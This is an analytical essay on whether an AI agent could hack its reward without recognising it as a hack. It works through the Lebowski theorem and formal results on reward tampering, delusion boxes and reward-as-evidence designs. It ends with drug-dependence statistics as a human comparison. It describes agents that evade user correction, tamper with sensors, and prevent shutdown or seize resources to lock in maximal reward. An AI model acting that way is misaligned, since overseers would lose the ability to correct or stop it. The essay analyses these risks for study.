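# Could an intelligent agent hack its own reward without representing that it is doing so?

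## The claim that an AI would hack its reward without noticing, and the doublethink objection

Reward hacking is behaviour by which an artificial agent gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. It arises because designers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score something that usually accompanies it, and an agent can raise that score without doing what they wanted. Much of the discussion concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. *Reward is not the optimization target*, an essay on what such training produces, quotes a textbook definition of reinforcement learning as learning "how to map situations to actions so as to maximize a numerical reward signal".

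Some people think a very capable AI agent would rather hack its reward than do anything difficult. Others reply that an agent will reject a hack it recognizes and has no motive to try one it doesn't. If both parts of this reply are right, a capable agent hacks its reward only by accident. The dispute therefore depends on whether an agent can pursue a hack without representing it as one, and people mean different things by several of the words in that question.

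### A chess program and its counter

In 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave a much-quoted example of a chess program whose goal is to win as many games as possible over its future. A counter in the program's memory records the number of games it has won.

The reward signal is the number an agent receives as a score for its behaviour, which in the chess program is the reading on the counter. The reward function is the rule or device that produces this number. In the chess program, it is the routine that adds one to the counter if the final position is a win. The utility function is the ranking of outcomes the program uses to choose between plans.

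An engineer can point to the counter and to the routine. The utility function is harder to locate (in a system that learned its behaviour, at least), and the best guide to it is what the program would choose. Suppose it has to choose between winning ten more games with a broken counter and winning none with the counter stuck at a million. A program that ranks outcomes by games won takes the ten games. A program that ranks them by the counter takes the million. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses a test of this sort to define a "reward optimizer", an agent that reliably takes the reward without the task over the task without the reward. (The task in the essay is eating pizza.)

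Reward hacking is the broad term, and it includes cases in which the scoring apparatus works as designed. The chess program might arrange thousands of games against an opponent that resigns on the first move. The counter would record these wins accurately, but the designers wanted good chess. Reward tampering is reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the reward function, its inputs or the reward signal. The program tampers if it writes a large number into the counter, rewrites the scoring routine so that every game counts as a win, or feeds the routine a false picture of the board. Tampering is also called wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a button to stimulate their own brains. Some of the rats kept pressing until they died of hunger or thirst, according to *what is wireheading*, a short explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum.

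An agent represents a hack, in the sense used here, if it carries the information that an action is a hack in a form that can affect its planning, whether or not it says so. Suppose the chess program tags certain plans as "raises the counter without a win". If its search for plans uses the tag, the program represents the hack. If the tag sits in a log file that the planning routine never reads, the program does not represent the hack, although an engineer could find the record. An observer could not tell the two programs apart by their behaviour alone. An agent can be a reward optimizer, as *Reward is not the optimization target* defines the term, without explicitly representing reward.

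### From Bach's joke to the amended rule

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asked readers to imagine an AI whose only goal is to amass paperclips. It improves itself, resists attempts to divert it, and eventually turns the Earth and then a growing region of space into paperclip factories. The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach countered in a tongue-in-cheek tweet that no superintelligent AI will "bother with a task that is harder than hacking its reward function". He called this the Lebowski theorem, after the idle hero of the film *The Big Lebowski*. Jason Kottke discussed the tweet on his blog in *The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence*, and Handelman (2018) reposted it that April in *Joscha Bach, Ph.D., ‘The Lebowski Theorem of Machine Superintelligence’*.

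Kottke's gloss goes a little further than Bach's tweet. Kottke describes an AI that foresees how much work the paperclips would take and medicates itself so that it no longer cares about them. That would change the AI's utility function, whereas Bach wrote about the reward function, and the two claims need different replies.

The joke has also been used as a serious argument that misaligned AI would be harmless. *The Lebowski Theorem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents this argument at length as part of a charitable reading of arguments against existential risk from AI, without endorsing them. Its example comes from Bill Hibbard, who proposed in 2001 that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and that this recognition serve as their reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected that such a machine might fill space with molecule-sized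 smiling faces. A defender of the Lebowski theorem grants that it could, but argues that it would have faster and less risky options than rebuilding the solar system. It could corrupt its cameras so that they transmit pictures of smiles, add to the smile counter directly, or edit its own code to set its utility to the largest number the computer can store. The defender reasons that a similar hack can be found for every catastrophe, and concludes that the likeliest misaligned AI is one that hacks itself and leaves people alone.

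(A commenter on the post had also met the theorem as an explanation of why nobody has seen any alien civilisations: they all wirehead themselves. He was not convinced, because natural selection would favour whichever individuals abstained. The same doubt applies to a population of AIs, in which a few abstainers would be enough to spoil the argument for harmlessness.)

By the post's account, most AI safety researchers reject the theorem, and they usually reply that an agent that knows it would be hacking its reward will refuse to do so. Omohundro's chess program has a model of the world that includes chess games, winning, and itself. Before it edits the counter, it considers a version of itself with the edit made. That version wins fewer games because it spends its time incrementing a number, so the program rejects the edit and protects the counter from interference. Yudkowsky's companion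 case deals with changes to the utility function itself. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can predict that he would then be more likely to kill, and he does not now want that. *Refutation of The Lebowski Theorem of Artificial Superintelligence*, Hein de Haan's essay for Towards Data Science, starts from a similar place and defines a paperclip maximiser's reward by the number of paperclips in the universe. On that definition a false reading on a counter adds no reward, but de Haan's "reward function" is then closer to what the chess example called a utility function.

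*The Lebowski Theorem* also offers two replies in defense of Bach. The first is that an agent may know it is hacking its reward and not care. Its designers rewarded it for the counter, and expecting it to prefer the "real" goal behind the counter projects a human attitude onto it. The second is that the knowing-agent reply makes alignment look both very hard and very easy. If a machine will understand what winning at chess really means firmly enough to reject every clever way of cheating, it ought to understand an instruction to avoid catastrophes just as firmly. The post also gives critics an answer to this second point, which is that designers will have many chances to get the safeguards wrong and one failure could be enough. A commenter doubted the assumption, shared by both sides, that the machine would end up with either goal. Training might instead give it a third goal that only correlates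 with the reward signal, such as a wish for chessboards, and it would then fill the universe with chessboards.

The amended rule came out of the comments, which seem to date from autumn 2022, when the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize was running, since one participant had just entered a comment for it. One commenter accepted that an advanced AI would recognise wireheading and avoid it, but thought it would still look for the easiest path to high utility that it did not recognise as wireheading or as manipulation of its own perceptions. He gave the example of a paperclip maximiser that stops because it reasons that an infinite universe already contains infinitely many paperclips. He wrote that one could forbid that path too, and then the next one, but would never know that the list of forbidden paths was long enough.

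The post's author replied with a "meta Lebowski" rule, which says that a superintelligent AI will not take on a task harder than hacking its reward function in a way it does not perceive as hacking. The author then shortened this to "One goes after the cheapest shortcut that one can justify." The two wordings differ slightly. An agent can fail to perceive a hack because it has a blind spot and never considered the question. To justify a shortcut, it must have considered the question and found an argument for taking the shortcut, as the paperclip maximiser does with its infinite universe. The second wording is much closer to what psychologists call motivated reasoning, in which someone reasons towards a conclusion they already want.

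### The doublethink objection, premise by premise

Another commenter objected to the amended rule in a few lines. With the steps numbered, the objection runs:

1. An agent that is unaware that an action X hacks its reward has no reason to do X.
2. An agent that is aware that X hacks its reward will not do X.
3. So, to do X, an agent would have to be aware and unaware that X hacks its reward. That is doublethink: holding at once, in one mind, that an action is a hack and that it is not.
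4. In any case, many people choose goals far harder than obtaining drugs.

The first three steps form a valid argument. If A means "the agent is aware that X hacks its reward" and D means "the agent does X", then premise 1 is that not-A implies not-D, and premise 2 is that A implies not-D. D then implies both A and not-A, a contradiction, so a consistent agent never does X. Keeping the amended rule requires rejecting a premise or showing that a word changes meaning during the argument. Step 4 is independent of the other three because it gives a counterexample to the rule without addressing the rule's mechanism.

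Premise 1 holds only if anything that could draw the agent to X depends on its knowing that X is a hack. This is a strong condition, because "X will bring a high score" and "X will bring a high score that I have not earned" are different pieces of information. An agent with only the first would have a reason to do X and would still, in one sense, be unaware that X is a hack. Premise 1 therefore requires either that an agent with the first always has the second, or that having the first counts as awareness. It also requires that the agent act only for reasons it represents, so that it never does X out of a habit left over from earlier rewards. The agent might also do X by accident, but this exception doesn't harm the objection, since nobody would call that pursuing a hack.

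Premise 2 holds only if the agent's utility function ranks outcomes by what the reward signal measures or includes a separate aversion to hacks. The chess program whose utility depends on winning games meets the first condition, but the one whose utility depends on a high counter meets neither, so knowing that an action is a hack gives it no reason to refuse. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* contrasts formal models of reinforcement-learning agents that choose to wirehead with agents of his own design that do not. The knowledge must also reach the part of the agent that makes the choice, which is why "represent" needed a definition tied to planning.

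Step 3 follows only if "aware" means the same thing in both premises. If it means knowing that X earns reward in premise 1 and knowing that X is cheating in premise 2, an agent can be aware in one sense and unaware in the other without contradiction. The step also treats the agent as a single, undivided mind at one time, with no earlier self that arranged its later ignorance. Omohundro, by contrast, expected an advanced AI's subcomponents to be tempted to counterfeit the measurement of utility, and thought the whole system would need something like an internal police force. The commenter who first described the subtler kind of wireheading made a similar point about bureaucracies, where departments make themselves look better than they are to whoever rewards them. The objection also requires the agent to hold the false belief alongside the true one. On many accounts, people can deceive themselves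 without doing so, by coming to hold a false belief because they have a motive for holding it.

Step 4 assumes that taking drugs is to a person roughly what hacking the reward function is to an AI, and that drugs are the more rewarding option over the period the person cares about. If addiction brings enough misery later, someone who turns drugs down is doing what a maximiser of reward would do, and the example is not a counterexample. The reason people abstain also matters. Hibbard says that he is not a methamphetamine addict because his motives refer to his model of the world, which would make him an instance of premise 2. The commenters disagreed even about the facts to be explained. One counted theft and feelings of self-importance as human forms of wireheading, while another insisted that people do things because they find them meaningful. Bach's claim was about superintelligent machines,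 so the human example counts against it only if the claim rests on something that people and such machines share.

### Whether the rule assumes a lazy AI

The same critic first objected that "bother" and "harder" are strange words to use about a machine, and asked whether everyone was assuming a lazy AI.

There is a literary tradition of lazy AI. Kottke added to his post a passage from Stanisław Lem's novel *The Futurological Congress* (1971), in which a sufficiently clever machine first considers whether it would be easier to do a task or to get out of it, and takes the easier course. Some of Lem's computers play stupid so that people will leave them in peace. Effort is bad in itself for such a machine, but a reward signal does not normally make it so. Unless the designers penalize the chess program for using time or computation, a win after a week of calculation adds as much to the counter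 as a win after a second.

But the rule can also apply to an agent that never minds work. *The Lebowski Theorem* claims that hacks are faster and more likely to succeed, and both of those affect how much reward such an agent can expect. Suppose an agent will run for T days and receives a reward of 1 for each day its signal is at the maximum. A plan that takes d days to complete and succeeds with probability p has an expected reward of p × (T − d), assuming the agent gets nothing before completion or after failure. Effort affects this value only if harder work takes longer, which raises d, or is more likely to fail, which lowers p.

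Suppose T is 1,000 days. Editing the counter takes one day and succeeds nine times in ten, so its expected reward is 0.9 × 999, or about 899. Earning the maximum honestly, by building factories, takes 400 days and succeeds half the time, so its expected reward is 0.5 × 600, or 300. The agent edits the counter because the expected reward is higher, and we don't need to assume that it is lazy. The Lebowski theorem then becomes the claim that an agent prefers the plan with the highest expected reward, and that this plan will usually be a hack.

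The restatement answers the critic's complaint but somewhat weakens the argument for harmlessness. One commenter pointed out that people would, within a few days, turn off a machine that openly hacked its reward. If the machine in the example gets three days of reward, the quick edit is worth 0.9 × 3, or 2.7. If the agent could instead spend 200 days making sure that nobody can switch it off, and then edit the counter, with a 60 per cent chance that the plan succeeds, that would be worth 0.6 × 800, or 480, which is more than either the quick edit or the factories. A machine that maximises expected reward would choose this plan, though a lazy machine would not. *What is wireheading* raises the same possibility, treating self-hacking as benign if the AI simply stops doing anything and as a problem if a powerful AI acts to keep people from interrupting it.

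The amended rule adds a first step, in which the agent rules out every plan that it represents as a hack. The agent then takes the remaining plan with the highest expected reward. This version doesn't depend on laziness either. It assumes that the agent has some reason to rule those plans out, and a program whose only goal was a high number on its counter would have none.

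## What an agent does when it knows an action would tamper with its reward

The doublethink objection works only if the agent refuses any action it knows to be a hack. Whether it does depends on what its utility function evaluates, which can be the state of the world it expects a plan to produce or the observations it expects to receive, including the reward signal.

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, set the two kinds of agent side by side. Both can hold the same beliefs. Let P(s | a) be the probability that action a leads to state s, and P(r | s) the probability of receiving reward r in that state. The world-directed agent picks the action with the highest value of

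Σ P(s | a) × u(s),

where u is its utility function. The reward-directed agent picks the action with the highest value of

Σ P(s | a) × P(r | s) × r.

Suppose two chess agents, one world-directed and one reward-directed, get 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Each can jam its reward sensor so that it always reads 1, but would lose the game by doing so. Both agents foresee the loss and the reading of 1. The world-directed agent scores the plan at −1 because it evaluates the game's result, while the reward-directed agent scores it at 1 because it evaluates the reading. Everitt and Hutter compare this difference to people's disagreement about whether to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user pleasant delusions but cuts them off from the real world. A reward-directed agent would enter the machine, and a world-directed agent would not.

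### Agents that score the state of the world

The argument that an agent would refuse goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which describes a chess program that declines to edit its own win counter. The program predicts what the edit would lead to and scores that future with its current utility function, which counts games won rather than the number on the counter. If it would win no games after the edit and 300 without it, the scores are 0 and 300.

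In the passage that *The Lebowski Theorem* quotes, Omohundro requires that the program's model represent chess games and winning correctly. A program whose model equated winning with a higher counter would follow the same steps and edit the counter. More intelligence would improve its predictions without changing what it counts as winning.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's example (2011), Gandhi refuses a pill that would change his utility function and make him want to kill, for the same reason. If he judged the killings by the values the pill would give him, he might well accept, since the later Gandhi would be content. Yudkowsky calls the general claim that agents refuse such changes a "folk theorem" and limits it to ordinary circumstances. The claim also assumes that Gandhi predicts the pill's effect correctly; if he mistook it for an aspirin, he would swallow it. Omohundro also expects almost all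 advanced systems to protect their utility functions and the devices that measure utility, but he allows for exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey drew a related distinction between reward maximisers and observation-utility maximisers. A reward maximiser adds up the rewards it expects to receive, while an observation-utility maximiser has its own function that assigns a value to a whole history of actions and observations. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) treats the second design as optimising a history-based reward function. Rewriting the device that issues rewards changes the numbers a reward maximiser will add up, but an observation-utility maximiser gains nothing by it because its function stays the same. However, an observation-utility maximiser still judges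 by what it observes and does, so someone who controls its observations can mislead it.

Everitt and colleagues also analyse a design that builds the last step of Omohundro's argument into a reinforcement learner. They call it current-reward-function optimisation and trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who proposed it in 2007 for agents that could rewrite any part of their own code. An ordinary reinforcement learner scores each future state by the reward function that will be in force when it gets there, whereas the redesigned agent uses the reward function in force when it makes its choice. If S_t is the state at a later time t and Θ_t is the reward function's settings at that time, the redesigned agent choosing at time k maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k), while the ordinary learner maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t).

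The running example is a small grid with two rocks and one diamond, which an agent can push into a goal area. The designers want diamonds. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine what a rock and a diamond are worth, and by mistake the agent starts with rocks at +1 and diamonds at −1. The user corrects both settings if the agent walks past, but the agent can also flip the settings itself by stepping on certain tiles.

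| What happens to the settings | What the agent then pushes into the goal area | Reward it receives | Score by its original settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Two rocks | 2 | 2 |
| The user corrects them | One diamond | 1 | −1 |
| The agent flips the diamond setting to +1 | Two rocks and the diamond | 3 | 1 |

An ordinary reinforcement learner maximizes the reward it will receive, so it changes the setting and collects everything. An agent that judges outcomes by its original settings, and foresees how a change would alter its later behaviour, avoids the tiles that change them. It also walks around the user because it knows that this prevents the user from correcting its settings, and it keeps gathering rocks permanently. Everitt and colleagues count this detour as tampering, because the designers assumed that the agent would not avoid correction.

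So premise 2 is somewhat doubtful even for the agents that suit it best. A world-directed agent avoids futures that score badly by its present goals, rather than tampering as such, so it won't inflate its reward, but it also won't let anyone repair its reward function.

Everitt and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the second result by planning as if its present settings would govern all its later actions, even if they are changed in the meantime. On that assumption, it has no reason to seek out or avoid either the user or the tiles. It passes the user, receives the correction, and gathers diamonds. However, it also won't protect its reward function against accidents. Both versions also depend on nobody reacting directly to the reward function. If other parties could inspect an agent's goals, for example, the agent might change them to convince those parties that it will cooperate,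 which is one way Yudkowsky's ordinary circumstances could fail to hold.

### Faked inputs and corrupted feedback

An agent can leave its reward function untouched and feed it false information. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. They also build a second version of the grid where the agent sees only four tiles at a time and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. Stepping on one special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to the camera lens. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then looking at the goal area. Having the agent judge plans by its current reward function doesn't stop this, because the reward function never changes.

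One remedy, proposed by Hibbard, is to compute reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just taped pictures of four diamonds to its lens believes that they are pictures, so it gets no reward for them. This works only if the reward function can read the agent's beliefs accurately and the agent's observations sometimes show how the task is going. An agent that valued believing it had succeeded would also have a motive to mislead its later self. The other remedy is to reward whole histories of actions and observations. In the grid, the designers could reward the agent only if it takes one step up, one step to the right, and stops, but anyone able to write that reward function could have programmed the steps directly.

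An agent can also tamper with its reward through human feedback. Designers often train a reward function on people's judgements, and an agent may gain reward by influencing those people or intercepting what they send. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and designs its own update, which sets the reward permanently to the maximum. The variant that ignores future changes to its reward function has no motive to do this, but it also can't prepare for the corrections it will get. An agent that does prepare for them has a motive to influence them.

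They propose a learning process whose expected result the agent cannot shift by its actions. One such agent treats feedback as evidence about a goal that is fixed but unknown to it. In the grid, it goes straight to the user if it knows the user is trustworthy. The agent may still behave unpleasantly, such as by forcefully interrogating the user to learn more, and it may make errors if the designers have misdescribed how feedback relates to the goal.

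### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what agents would do if they had complete control of their own inputs. They gave each agent a delusion box, a device that every observation passes through on its way from the rest of the environment to the agent. Each action has two parts, an ordinary act in the environment and a short program for the box. The initial program passes observations on unchanged, but the agent can replace it with any other, including one that ignores the environment and outputs whatever the agent has specified.

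The agents are variants of AIXI, an idealised learner that considers every environment a computer program could produce and weighs them all when it plans. No real machine could run AIXI, but it is useful for studying what an agent with unlimited capability would do. The variants differ in their utility functions and in how they weigh the future.

The reinforcement learner values the reward in its observations, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step.

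The goal-seeker gets utility once, when its observations meet some condition, and each step of delay halves that utility. It programs the box to produce the shortest series of observations that meets the condition. If the honest route takes 10 steps and the fake one takes 3, then by Ring and Orseau's formula the agent uses the box when it thinks the probability that the box exists is above 2 to the power of 3 − 10, or about 0.8 per cent. Of the four agents, this one comes closest to the Lebowski theorem, because its utility depends directly on speed. It also shows that an agent with a goal can still wirehead if the goal is a pattern of observations.

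The prediction-seeker gets utility for each correct forecast of its next observation. The environment is complicated and will sometimes surprise it, so it uses the box to make its observations predictable.

The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, so it looks for observations it cannot predict. It learns nothing about the world behind the box from a program it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau argue that an ideal version of this agent would not consistently use the box, and that it is the only one of the agents that behaves as its designers intended.

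For the reinforcement learner they derive a threshold. Let P be the probability the agent gives to there being a box, and let r be the reward it expects per step if there is a box and it doesn't use it. Rewards run from 0 to 1. If it tries to use the box, it gets 1 when the box exists, and in the worst case nothing when it doesn't, so the plan is worth at least P. If it works honestly, it gets r when the box exists, and in the best case 1 when it doesn't, so honest work is worth at most P × r + (1 − P). The agent is certain to prefer the box once

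P > P × r + (1 − P).

Collecting the terms in P gives P × (2 − r) > 1, or P > 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67. An agent that expects nothing from honest work (r = 0) switches by P = 0.5, and one that expects 0.9 (r = 0.9) switches by about P = 0.91.

These are upper limits on how long the agent waits, because the derivation assumes the worst case for the box and the best case for honest work in a world without one. If the agent lost nothing by trying the box and honest work gave a reward of 0.5 in either world, any probability above zero would be enough to make it try.

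Knowledge has the opposite effect here from the one premise 2 describes. The agent does its task while it doubts that the box exists, and tampers once it is confident that the box is there. It needs no false belief, and nothing hides what the action is from the part that plans. Ring and Orseau add that, unlike a person on drugs, the reinforcement learner can still reason and receive information, since it only has to overwrite the reward. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, by contrast, have to cut off their own information about the world.

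These results are presented as arguments, not full proofs, and the agents behave as they do because of how they are defined. The results don't show whether training would give a real system a utility function of this kind.

### Whether reward or what it stands for is the goal

The contrast so far assumes that the designers have chosen the utility function's input. In reinforcement learning, the agent usually has to infer its goal from its rewards. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can never determine whether its goal is the reward or the thing the reward stands for. If people send a large reward because they like the state of the world, the agent may conclude that they liked the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

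In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. A camera reads the number, and the reading becomes the agent's reward. All the agent's past rewards have matched both the number on the box and the number the camera saw. In a short article in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter describe how the agent could test which of the two its reward follows. It puts a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. If the box displays 0.4 and the paper has a 1 on it, the agent receives 1, which shows that its reward follows the camera's reading and not the box.

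Experiments can keep moving the agent's idea of its goal closer to the agent itself, but they can't move it back to the box. To refute the camera hypothesis, the agent would have to receive a reward that differed from the camera's reading. That reward would still have to arrive by some channel, so a hypothesis about a later point in the channel, such as the number that travels down the wire, would survive.

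Michael Cohen explains the assumptions one by one in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In plain terms there are six:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, and so understands the value of finding out which hypothesis is true.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis its designers prefer.
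4. Experiments cost it little.
5. It has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It is likely to beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument depends most on the third assumption, which Cohen thinks fails for a chess program. "I get reward when I win" is a far simpler hypothesis than one about a computer on planet Earth that simulates a chess game and evaluates the result, so a rational program wouldn't spend time on the second. This partly defends Omohundro's example, but only for machines whose tasks give them no reason to think about computers and cameras. An agent that already models such things in detail for its work needs to add little to that model to form a hypothesis about its own camera.

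One of the interviewers suggested covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that people would need some signal, such as a button, to tell the agent this. The camera hypothesis would then become "reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button", which is slightly more complicated but still fits everything the agent has observed. He thought designers might keep adding such complications until the agent dismissed the hypothesis, and said he would like to see people study this.

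(Cohen also answered the argument that trained agents need not want reward at all. An agent that moves through a series of unfamiliar video games, he said, must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about what it should be trying to do.)

An agent that has run the paper experiment does not clearly fit the amended Lebowski rule, because it still represents the hack. It knows that it has covered the camera, but it doesn't consider this cheating because the action no longer conflicts with its goal as it understands it. In Cohen's argument, the agent defends its reward against people, so it must also expect them to object. Its plans therefore depend on information that the designers did not intend the action.

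### Using reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's value reinforcement learning predates Cohen's argument and partly answers it. The agent assumes that a true utility function exists and treats each reward as evidence about it. But Everitt and Hutter prove that, without further modification, this agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reinforcement learner does.

They illustrate this with a chess agent that is unsure what its principal (the person or program that rewards it) wants. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 in either case. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report 1. It assumes that a reward of 1 after a loss is possible only if losing is good, so it foresees becoming certain that losing is good. It therefore values the plan at 1 and prefers it to the neutral position.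 The agent manufactures evidence for the goal that is easiest to satisfy, which resembles the motivated reasoning in the shorter wording of the amended rule.

The remedy is to restrict the agent's choice of actions. It has two ways of predicting the reward in a state. B(r | s) is the probability of the reward it will actually receive, given the condition of its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability of the reward that the state deserves, given what the agent now believes about the true utility function. The agent may take only those actions after which B and C agree. After the rigged loss, B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 while C gives it 1/3, so the constraint rules the action out. Among the actions that remain, the reward drops out of the calculation, and the agent maximises

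Σ P(s | a) × C(u) × u(s),

where C(u) is the probability it currently gives to utility function u. Losing is now worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1, or −1/3, which is worse than the neutral position's 0, so the agent tries not to lose. It can still learn from the rewards that come in. Everitt and Hutter's comparison is with a fridge, where deciding to look inside shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether there is milk, though seeing the milk should.

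They also ran a toy simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five conditions of the world with one of four conditions of the sensor. The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at the highest reward. The constrained agent worked out accurate probabilities for the utility functions, and under most settings its constraint permitted only actions that left the sensor intact.

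This agent doesn't need a list of forbidden hacks. That answers the worry, raised in the comment that prompted the amended rule, that no such list would be long enough. The agent does represent the hack in the sense used here, because the gap between B and C carries the information and determines which actions are available to the agent.

The theorem has considerable limits. It covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward, and it requires B and C to agree whenever the sensors are sound. Someone must supply beliefs about utility functions that meet this condition. Everitt and Hutter suggest extracting them from a few states known to be free of tampering, and two such states were enough in the simulation. They also acknowledge that some utility functions directly reward self-delusion. If the agent's candidates include "the higher the camera's number, the better", the constraint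 won't exclude it. This is Cohen's camera hypothesis again, and the designers must exclude it through their choice of the agent's initial beliefs.

### Why care about the "real" goal?

The Lebowski side's first reply was that a rewarded agent has no reason to prefer the real goal to the proxy. In *The Lebowski Theorem*, the defender imagines giving the chess machine a function that determines who won and a counter that records the result, and says the machine would not replace this definition of winning with a deeper one. This seems right, because Omohundro's argument gives no reason to think a machine would have access to intentions that its designers failed to build in.

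But the rejoinder conflates the who-won function with the counter. Suppose the machine evaluates plans by applying the function to the games it predicts. Editing the counter adds no games for the function to assess, so the machine leaves the counter alone. This doesn't require the machine to value chess as people understand it. It would play thousands of opponents who resign at once if the function classified those games as wins. If the machine instead evaluates plans by the counter's predicted reading, the rejoinder is correct and the machine makes the edit. Omohundro assumed the first kind of machine, while the defender of the theorem has the second in mind.

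The second rejoinder was that an agent able to recognize every way of cheating at chess should also be able to understand an instruction to avoid catastrophe, which would make alignment easy. But an agent can understand a goal without having it. The agent that gathers rocks can predict that the user would change its settings, and it uses that prediction to avoid the user. If it understood better what the user wants, it would be better at avoiding correction.

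Resisting tampering also requires much less than having the right goal. The rock-gatherer needs only a goal about the world and the habit of judging the future by its present standards, and a mistaken goal works as well as the intended one. An AI could therefore guard its goal reliably even if people find it hard to choose that goal well.

The rejoinder has some force against generalising from chess, where a programmer can define a win exactly. Everitt and Hutter point out that a utility function for a goal like making humans happy is hard to write, and that it usually has to evaluate the agent's internal picture of the world, which its designers may be unable to read. Designers who can't write such a function will probably use a reward signal instead, in which case the agents most likely to tamper are those given the vaguest and most ambitious tasks.

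### Whether a knowing tamperer would be harmless

People find the Lebowski theorem comforting because it describes an AI that hacks itself and then does nothing. Ring and Orseau tested a version of this scenario by letting the environment alter the agent's code. In a simplified case, the program is either the original reinforcement learner, which sets the delusion box to report a reward of 1, or a simpleton that always makes it report 0. The agent then receives full reward exactly when its original program is intact. An agent that aimed only to preserve its program would have the same utility at every step, so the two agents have the same best behaviour.

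After tampering, the reinforcement learner therefore only has to survive. Survival is harder for the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker, because using the box prevents them from observing approaching danger. Ring and Orseau suggest that such an agent might first look for a safe state in which to use the box, which it could reach by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating.

In Cohen's interview with Hear This Idea, a host asked why an agent clever enough to defend itself against comets wouldn't just change a line of its own code, which looks far easier. Cohen answered that it might well do so, but would also have to stop people from shutting the computer down the next day. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the agent takes over the world, neutralises the people who could threaten its dominance, and then gives itself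 maximal reward.

On this view, the agent always has a reason to acquire more energy, because more energy can always reduce the remaining risk a little. In Cohen's example, an agent would take resources from people to raise its chance of permanent maximal reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, an improvement of less than one in a million. This follows if the agent maximises exactly and using energy is not a disadvantage in itself. An agent that stopped once its prospects were good enough would not behave this way, and the argument includes no estimate of how close a real system would come to this ideal.

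Cohen doubts that other AIs could keep such an agent in check if they wanted reward too. The most capable one could offer to build a helper that secured maximal reward for all of them, and they would have no reason to refuse.

A short horizon makes more difference. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards has little use for a fortress, and even the experiment with the paper may take too much of that time. Cohen also expects that a long-term planner too weak to win a contest with people would be shut off if it did anything that looked bad, so such actions would be a poor way to earn reward. It would have good reason to do its assigned work and leave the camera alone, and people watching it could not easily distinguish it from an agent that cared about the work.

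## Why most people do not choose drugs over hard goals

The critic ends the doublethink objection by observing that many people spend years on medical degrees, novels and children, even though drugs are fairly easy to get. The critic reasons that these people wouldn't bother if every intelligent agent took the easiest route to reward.

Most people do not choose drugs over hard goals. According to UN News' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026), 331 million people used drugs other than alcohol and tobacco in 2024, or 6.2 per cent of those aged 15 to 64. Far fewer people develop a drug use disorder. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated in its 2024 report that 64 million people had one in 2022, a little over a fifth of those who had used drugs that year. Treatment probably doesn't explain why the number isn't higher, since only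 one in 12 people with a disorder is in treatment, according to UNODC's *World Drug Report 2026* (2026).

Many people who take no drugs have never felt the reward that drugs produce. People who have tried a drug and then carried on with something else are better evidence that people will turn down that reward for other goals.

### What happens to people who try a drug

*Comparative Epidemiology of Dependence on Tobacco, Alcohol, Controlled Substances, and Inhalants* (Anthony, Warner and Kessler, 1994) reports on a survey of 8,098 Americans aged 15 to 54, who were interviewed in person between 1990 and 1992. A person counted as dependent if they had shown at least three of nine signs, such as withdrawal symptoms or failed attempts to cut down, for a month or repeatedly over a longer period.

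In *Probability and predictors of transition from first use to dependence* (2010), Lopez-Quintero, Pérez de los Cobos and colleagues used a later national survey to estimate how likely users of four drugs were to become dependent within ten years of starting and over a lifetime. The table shows their estimates, as quoted by the reference website Drug Policy Facts, beside the earlier ones.

| Drug | Share of users with a history of dependence (Anthony and colleagues) | Chance of dependence within ten years (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) | Lifetime chance of dependence (Lopez-Quintero and colleagues) |
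|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco or nicotine | 31.9% | 15.6% | 67.5% |
| Heroin | 23.1% | no estimate | no estimate |
| Cocaine | 16.7% | 14.8% | 20.9% |
| Alcohol | 15.4% | 11.0% | 22.7% |
| Cannabis | 9.1% | 5.9% | 8.9% |

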